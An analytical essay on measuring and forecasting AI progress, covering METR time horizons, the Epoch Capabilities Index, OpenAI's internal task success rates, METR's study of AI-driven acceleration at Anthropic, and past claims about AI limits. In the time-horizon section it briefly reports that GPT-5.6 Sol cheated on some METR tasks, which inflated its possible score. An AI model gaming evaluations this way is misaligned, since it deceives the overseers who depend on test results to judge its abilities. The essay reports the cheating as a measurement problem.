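A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to a working week

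| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first five figures come from a January 2026 update by METR (2026). Its margins of error are wide, running from 2.8 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, the figures rose about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 in under three years, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

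The horizon's measured growth rate depends on the period chosen. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's January update gives 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post that uses METR's data, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, but also plots a slowdown to the old rate by the end of 2026. The measured rate also depends on the tasks used. When METR enlarged its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the new tasks made older models look weaker and newer ones stronger.

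Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, this would happen around the end of 2027. If each takes 196 days, the rate over the whole series, it would happen in early 2030.

METR's fitting program also mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. For strong models, this moved the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The first five figures in the table predate this correction, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes it.

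Alexander Barry of METR (2026) then tested how much the results depend on other choices. In one test, he changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the record, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did especially well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

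These problems get worse as models come close to passing every task. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours. The longest estimates are also probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. When a model passes nearly all the tasks, METR has to guess where its success rate would fall to 50%. METR has therefore warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

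OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated when METR tested it in June. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a new assessment that METR published on 20 November 2026, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also relays that the length of task that AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they are close to METR's earlier trend.

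The models did much worse when the work required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing tests is an ordinary part of a METR researcher's job, so a model can have a time horizon of a week on well-defined tasks and still be unable to do that job.

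### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon covers little besides software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, is broader. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd describes it as a combination of 37 benchmarks. The index uses the same kind of S-shaped curves that Ho and colleagues fitted to test scores, so it can compare models that were not tested on all the same benchmarks.

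The index's units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but the 20-point difference doesn't show how much more work GPT-5 can do, and there is no known score at which a model could replace an accountant. The index is useful mainly for showing whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

Epoch AI tested this in April 2026. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers compared eight curves, which fall into three groups:

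- a single straight line, meaning steady progress
- straight lines with a change, either at a date chosen by the fitting program or between reasoning models and other models
- five smooth curves that bend upwards, ranging from one that barely accelerates to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date

The researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and measured how well it predicted the next six months. Then they moved the date forward and repeated this. A curve that fits old data closely but predicts later data badly will score poorly on this test.

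The researchers applied the test to four measures of capability. They found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of them: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, an index from the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have trained for less. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

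The evidence that progress sped up in 2024 is therefore good, at least in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. It is much less clear whether progress changed speed once or is still accelerating. On any single measure, several of the curves fit about equally well, but separate lines imply steady progress at the new rate, while a hyperbola implies a singularity. If the change came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning from a very low base, as Ord's analysis suggests, progress could slow down again.

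### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Benchmarks use tasks that somebody chose because they make good tests. AI companies can also see how their agents do on the work their own researchers need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives estimated success rates for agents working on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
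| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

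These rates are far below what METR's results would suggest. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google published similar data to OpenAI's, but for a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons predicted from models' ECI scores and METR's past results, which are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

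Naam's 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's own number because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. These adjustments favour the AI, so they make the gap smaller.

METR's formula provides a rough check on Naam's number. If the two rows of OpenAI's table stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the October rates imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The exact agreement with Naam is partly luck, since this calculation leaves out his adjustments and extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes, but it suggests his number is about the right size.

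The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted. Agents seem to be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. This may be partly because researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder work, which lowers the success rate.

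Part of the gap between tests and work arises because they compare AI with different people. METR's professionals see each task for the first time, so METR says a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code might need far less time. Naam cites an estimate that experts could be up to ten times faster. If they were ten times faster, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold, and most of it would come from how the tests and the work records measure human time.

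The remainder probably reflects how messy real work is. An automatic check can pass work that a colleague would reject. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the projects' tests. Real tasks also depend on earlier conversations, unwritten preferences and other people's unfinished work.

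The gap, a factor of 33, is about five doublings. If real work improved at the rate of OpenAI's 50% horizon, five doublings would take about two years. At the much slower rate of the 80% horizon, they would take about eight. Both estimates rest on only four numbers, but transformative AI would still be plausible within a lifetime even with the longer delay. That delay would, however, make a forecast wrong if it treated METR's trend as a direct measure of what AI can do at work.

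### From tasks to jobs

The time horizon also varies widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. In a later note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa wrote that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models interpret images poorly. He estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR found exponential growth in other areas too, so the short horizons may be temporary, but AI will not be able to do all of a job that mixes several kinds of work until it can do every one of them.

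Longer tasks aren't always harder for AI, either. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark uses freelance programming jobs with known prices, which should roughly track the hours the jobs take. Kwa notes that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it, and that he doesn't know why.

LeCun's point about accumulating errors also applies to whole projects. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each step right and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will complete a ten-step project about 11% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they notice and fix many of them. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious errors. An agent that could reliably tell when it had failed might replace more human work than one that could complete longer tasks.

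OpenAI's records are better evidence about jobs than the benchmarks are, because the tasks come from real jobs. But the records cover only one unusual occupation at a company that builds the tools, and a success rate for separate tasks doesn't measure the work of deciding which tasks are worth doing.

One of Karnofsky's tests for transformative AI requires it to do most jobs at roughly human cost. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $600,000 over a working year. Agents able to help with advanced work can therefore cost as much as a highly paid employee. This figure is not the cost of replacing a researcher, since the researcher was still working and may have got far more done with the agents' help.

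### METR's study of Anthropic

If AI is already speeding up AI development, today's success rates may soon be out of date. Anthropic let METR look for evidence of such a speed-up in its internal records between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and employee surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. It published its findings on 5 November.

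The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

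METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this share was very uncertain. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute more quickly. On METR's central estimates, progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

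Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, they reported being around 12 times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and because a company speeds up less than its individual workers do. For example, researchers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments to finish.

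A separate survey by METR (2026) also suggests that people overestimate the benefit. Respondents said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

Controlled trials could in principle show how much AI helps with real work, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) tried to compare developers' work on tasks with and without AI. Some developers avoided submitting the tasks for which AI would help most, because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less helpful than it is.

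METR's estimate for Anthropic could be too high for several reasons. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, making later progress look fast by comparison. Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully rule out this explanation, since Anthropic could also have hired more people or run more experiments. The estimate could also be too low if automation has continued to speed up since the most recent data.

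Outsiders can do little to resolve this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the public version of a roughly 100-page report, and the models that matter most are unreleased. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report published with the model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models.

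Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check, agreed with many of its conclusions and promised that Anthropic would do its own analysis.

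METR has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free access to their models. Its judgement deserves considerable weight, but much less than evidence other researchers could examine.

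Anthropic had been more cautious in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which did not report a sustained doubling caused by AI. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic's and METR's assessments are easier to reconcile than they look, because METR's doubling includes speedups from every cause, and its central estimate for AI alone is also below two times. METR's margin of error is wide enough that AI alone could have caused a doubling, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

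Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR found no limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would be a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public report.

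## Predicted limits of AI and what became of them

METR looked for obstacles at one company over the next 12 months, but Premise 4, that today's failures are not permanent limits, covers decades. The main evidence for it is historical. People have made claims about what machines could not do for as long as AI research has existed, so there has been time to check many of them.

### Chess, pronouns and trophies

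In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Hubert Dreyfus observed that no chess program could play even at amateur level, and he expected little more from programs that search through possible moves. Strong players see which part of the board matters instead of counting out thousands of continuations. Dreyfus thought that programs, which could only count, would be overwhelmed by the number of possible positions. About two years later, a program called Mac Hack beat him. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

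Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965, and he was right about how people play chess. But he wrongly assumed that a machine had to play the same way. A machine beat the world champion in 1997 without playing like a person, mostly because hardware had become faster. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions. It used a neural network to pick out the promising moves, which is something like the ability Dreyfus had described in people.

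Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of common sense in 2012, using sentences called Winograd schemas. One is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "small" replaces "big". The researchers argued that statistics about which words occur together would not help. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right, when guessing would get about half. In 2019 a Transformer that had learned from a large body of text, and then from about 40,000 similar problems, got 90%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a later paper by Davis, Morgenstern and others, accepts that programs had passed the test, but not that the programs had common sense.

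Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks, published a list of GPT-2's mistakes in January 2020. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, the model gave the total as five. GPT-3 came out that year with the same basic design and over 100 times as many parameters. When Scott Alexander tried many of Marcus's prompts on a version of GPT-3 in 2022, it answered most of them sensibly. Scale probably accounts for most of the improvement, though OpenAI had by then also trained the model to follow instructions.

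Marcus and Davis had already published a second list, of GPT-3's mistakes. One prompt described a person adding a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinking it, and the model continued, "You are now dead." Later models handle such questions easily, but it is hard to say why, because developers changed their training methods as well as the size of their models, and published examples can end up in training data.

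In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He said that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it from text. GPT-4, released 14 months later, correctly answered questions about such situations.

### Tests built to resist AI

Other researchers designed whole tests around what AI could not do.

| Test | Early result | Later result | What changed |
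|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) | Reasoning models and more inference compute |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% (GPT-4.5, 2025) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) | Better reasoning models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (all models, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Newer models |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Newer models and a corrected test |

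François Chollet, then at Google, published the first ARC test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure intelligence separately from skill. A model that has practised on millions of examples may be very skilled but have very little intelligence. The Decoder reports that Chollet compared skill to travelling on an existing road network, and intelligence to building roads to new places.

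According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, most approaches scored under 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024. GPT-3 scored zero, and GPT-4o scored only 5% despite using far more training compute. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored 76%, or 88% with 172 times as much computing power per puzzle. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public example puzzles, but the test puzzles were new. Chollet had been right that making pre-trained models larger would not be enough, but the new method that was needed arrived five years after he published the test.

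ARC-AGI-2 uses puzzles that combine several rules. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. A player who takes more actions than people do gets a lower score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) justifies abandoning fixed puzzles on the grounds that developers' training data had grown to target them directly. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that every leading model scored under 1% at the launch in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then got 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model of its abilities.

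The test conditions accounted for part of the limit. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described letting Sol keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long session to make room for more. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with features of this kind. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different conditions. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a gain of 54.9 percentage points in two months.

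In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the games, says its staff had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it succeeded. For comparison, they had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real situations lack.

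FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from specialists. When the first set came out in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025, is harder and contains research-level problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had solved the tier's last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated. Reasoning models suit such problems because a program can check the final answers. That June, Epoch AI had fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the early and late scores are not strictly comparable.

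High scores deserve some suspicion when the developer chooses the test conditions. Fortune (2026) found a note on OpenAI's launch page saying that each score was the highest achieved at any effort level. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that OpenAI's technical documentation did not always properly explain how the company had run its tests. These practices are a reason to doubt small differences between models, but they can't explain a rise from 5% to 98%.

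### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did about as well as reasoning models. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but above a certain level of difficulty both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that level, the reasoning models began to produce less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method hardly helped.

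Marcus asked whether Apple's results were a knockout blow for language models. Within days, Alex Lawsen published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. It objected that some of the larger puzzles required more text than a model could output, and that some puzzles about pairs of people crossing a river in a small boat had no solution. Apple's researchers had counted failures on these puzzles as failures of reasoning. Models did well when Lawsen asked them to write a program that solves a 15-disc tower, which takes 32,767 moves.

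The second objection is decisive for the river puzzles, and later researchers found that a model could solve very large versions when they used only solvable ones. The objection about length is weaker, because the models were already failing at around eight to ten discs, and the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs fit comfortably in the space available. Lawsen later said he had written the piece partly as a joke and it contained mistakes.

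Occasional slips over a long series of moves are a more mundane explanation for much of the failure. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used a small, cheap model, asked it for one move at a time, and repeated each request until one answer had come up clearly more often than any other. They also told it the strategy, so the experiment tested careful execution more than planning. Apple's researchers had found a real limit on what one model could write out in a single attempt, and Meyerson and colleagues removed it by changing how they used the model, without any increase in scale.

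### Predictions that AI would arrive sooner

Overly optimistic predictions about AI have been equally embarrassing. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within 20 years, "of doing any work a man can do".

Disappointment with such promises twice led to an "AI winter", a period when funding collapsed. In 1966 an American committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs made of rules that engineers collected from specialists.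 These were expensive to maintain and failed outside their narrow subjects, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987.

Self-driving cars are a good recent example. In 1995 a car built at Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a drive across the United States, with people working the pedals. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that there would be over a million robotaxis the next year. Neither happened. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon drive. By 2025 it was giving 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities, but only in areas it had mapped.

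### Why neither list gives a base rate

Counting the entries in these lists can't show how often sceptics or optimists turn out to be right, because of the way people compile them. A claim that AI will never do something can only be settled by being proved wrong, so a list of settled "never" claims contains only failures, however sensible most such claims are. Among predictions with a deadline, writers collect the embarrassing ones and leave out those that came true, because those soon look obvious.

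Test designers add a further bias because they look for tasks just beyond what models can do. A test is of little use if models already pass it or if none will come close for 30 years. Benchmarks therefore consist mostly of problems that were about to become solvable.

A fairer record would start from a list fixed in advance. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a key and hanging up a dress shirt, which he expected to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. But its robots were less capable than that score suggests. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, reports that they succeeded on average in about 52% of attempts at these challenges and had not shown that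 they could use a key on a lock they hadn't practised on.

Chess is on both lists because Simon was wrong about when AI would succeed at it, and Dreyfus was wrong that searching wouldn't work. Together, the lists are weak evidence against claims that AI can't do something and against claims that it will do it within a few years.

### Four kinds of limit

Critics use the word "limit" for at least four things, which have very different implications.

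Some limits on AI have been proved mathematically. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. This holds however much computing power a machine has, but it doesn't give people an advantage, since nobody has shown that they can decide such questions either. Theorems about a particular design are more useful, but a different design may avoid the limit. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot learn some very simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with one more layer learns this function easily, but many readers took the proof as evidence against neural networks in general.

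Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose between 2020 and 2024, even though their training compute grew enormously. Flat scores despite scaling are good evidence that a method needs changing, but only if the test can register small gains. Every model scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3 at first. Because test scores follow an S-shaped curve, nobody could tell from those scores whether success was six months or 20 years away.

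Where AI is improving slowly, the existing method may be good enough, but overcoming the limit could take many years. If a system's failure rate halves every two years, going from 98% to 99.99% reliability takes about 15 years.

Nobody has tested under controlled conditions whether an AI system could run a laboratory for three years. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* describes an assessment of Astra by the AGI Society, a research association, that separates untested abilities like this one from tasks the model has failed. This separation is sensible because critics often treat an untested ability as missing, while enthusiasts assume the model has it.

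### Learning from experience

People get better at a job by doing it, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can therefore carry lessons forward only as text, in notes or in the session record.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) measured how well this works using *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based game too obscure for models to know. A player can complete up to 21 objectives. Leading models played up to 30 games and kept notes, knowing that only the last fifth of their games would count, but their scores stayed flat. An expert loses about 0.6 cards to fatigue each round and random play loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. They also kept choosing similar starting decks, although a good deck can double the maximum score. Even with an expert's strategy guide, they completed only 2 to 3.5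 more objectives.

This was in July 2026. In September Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen of Epoch AI reported. The best of 13 human players had found the same trick. After Epoch AI banned the card, Astra still did better on average than the median person. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* also measures how much models gain from practice by comparing runs of ten games with runs of two. In July the gain was zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models were gaining two or three.

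Learning from experience was therefore flat in July and improving by October. Outside auditors had complained that the experiment made learning harder than necessary, for instance by condensing models' earlier work without warning, so the true gains may be larger.

The case that a new idea is needed is still strong. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the present method to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil a written account of what went wrong. Some skills can't be passed on in writing. Ten games also amount to perhaps 30 hours of human play, whereas an employee learns for years, and notes covering years of work may become too long to use. According to Diario TI, the research firm Forrester classes Astra as an early form of AGI but accepts that Astra's learning lasts only for a session.

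### Learning from little data

The newest measurements here are Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. In a game it had never seen, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the typical person. But this is learning within a task, and nobody has shown a comparable gain in training, where models still need far more language than a child does.

A system that learns quickly within a task can make up for slow training when the task resembles something in its training data. The strongest argument that a new idea is needed is that the most valuable tasks, such as founding a new branch of science, may not resemble anything in that data.

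Some evidence suggests that very different methods can learn from a few examples. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that looks for the shortest rule consistent with the examples in an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. It solved 13% of the public test puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Adding it to the neural network that won the 2025 competition produced a score of 31.5%, against the winner's 24%. These scores are well below what the largest models reach, but the program uses hardly any computing power and no training text, so the largest models' method is clearly not the only one that works.

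### Long and messy work

The evidence on this limit looks most like steady improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a rise in scores on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, from about 12% to 66%, within a few points of human performance. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra, which takes roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for Sol, which takes 75.

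Long tasks are much easier for AI when it can easily check its work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which an agent must rewrite a program that it can run but whose code it cannot read. Models completed projects that would take a person about a week. The agent can compare its version with the original any number of times, so it doesn't have to guess what the program should do.

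Those who think a new idea is necessary can point to this contrast. Reinforcement learning works by checking answers, and nobody can quickly check whether a hiring decision or a five-year research plan was good. A model that can't tell when its work is wrong will not improve by doing more of it. But OpenAI's agents nearly tripled their success rate on its researchers' longest tasks in seven months, without any announced change of approach. The argument that a new idea is necessary will look much stronger if the gains level off well short of what companies need.

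### Robots and hands

Rivière and Denain's study of February 2026 assessed robots on 14 tasks, judging how reliable and fast they were and whether they could cope with new objects and places. Eleven of the tasks involve handling things:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
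| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse |

Robots did better at the three navigation tasks and were at least in pilot use for all of them. A robot can safely be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

Speed is a lesser obstacle, because a robot that takes five times as long can work while its owner is out. The main obstacle is transfer to new situations. One company's robot folded napkins for 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, but that run included no other items. Another company's robots have folded unfamiliar clothes in an unfamiliar home, which is the best evidence of transfer in the study. Nobody has tested transfer for most household tasks, so this limit belongs partly under "improving slowly" and partly under "never measured". Results from controlled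 settings can be misleading, since Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks in one simulated test but at 12% of real household tasks.

Understanding AI, a newsletter, argues that humanoid robots will need many years, and maybe decades, of development. To handle an object, a robot must predict how the object will react, which it mostly doesn't have to do when dancing or running. It must also be cheap, durable and safe around people. There is no equivalent of the web for data on touch and movement, so developers have to record most of it themselves.

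Progress in language models might bring capable robots sooner, though so far it has helped only a little. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that robotics companies mostly train their own models on their own data, so improvements in chatbots rarely improve robots. It thinks that sufficiently capable models could change this by controlling robots themselves or improving how robots learn. In tests by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but completed real navigation tasks when they sent commands to a separate, trained controller. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that one of its models has since completed robot tasks 20 times faster than the previous human record. But that result concerns operating a robot, and the hard part of folding a shirt is controlling the fingers.

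### Will the next limit fall too?

The argument from history is that AI has overcome many supposed limits, so it will overcome the present ones too. This induction is only as good as the resemblance between the cases. The tests that AI has passed all involved symbols on a computer, took hours at most and had answers that a program could check, and developers could easily generate practice material for them. A new version of ARC-AGI would share all these features, so it probably wouldn't remain unsolved for long. The argument is weaker for running a company, which shares few of them, and for cooking in a stranger's kitchen, which shares almost none.

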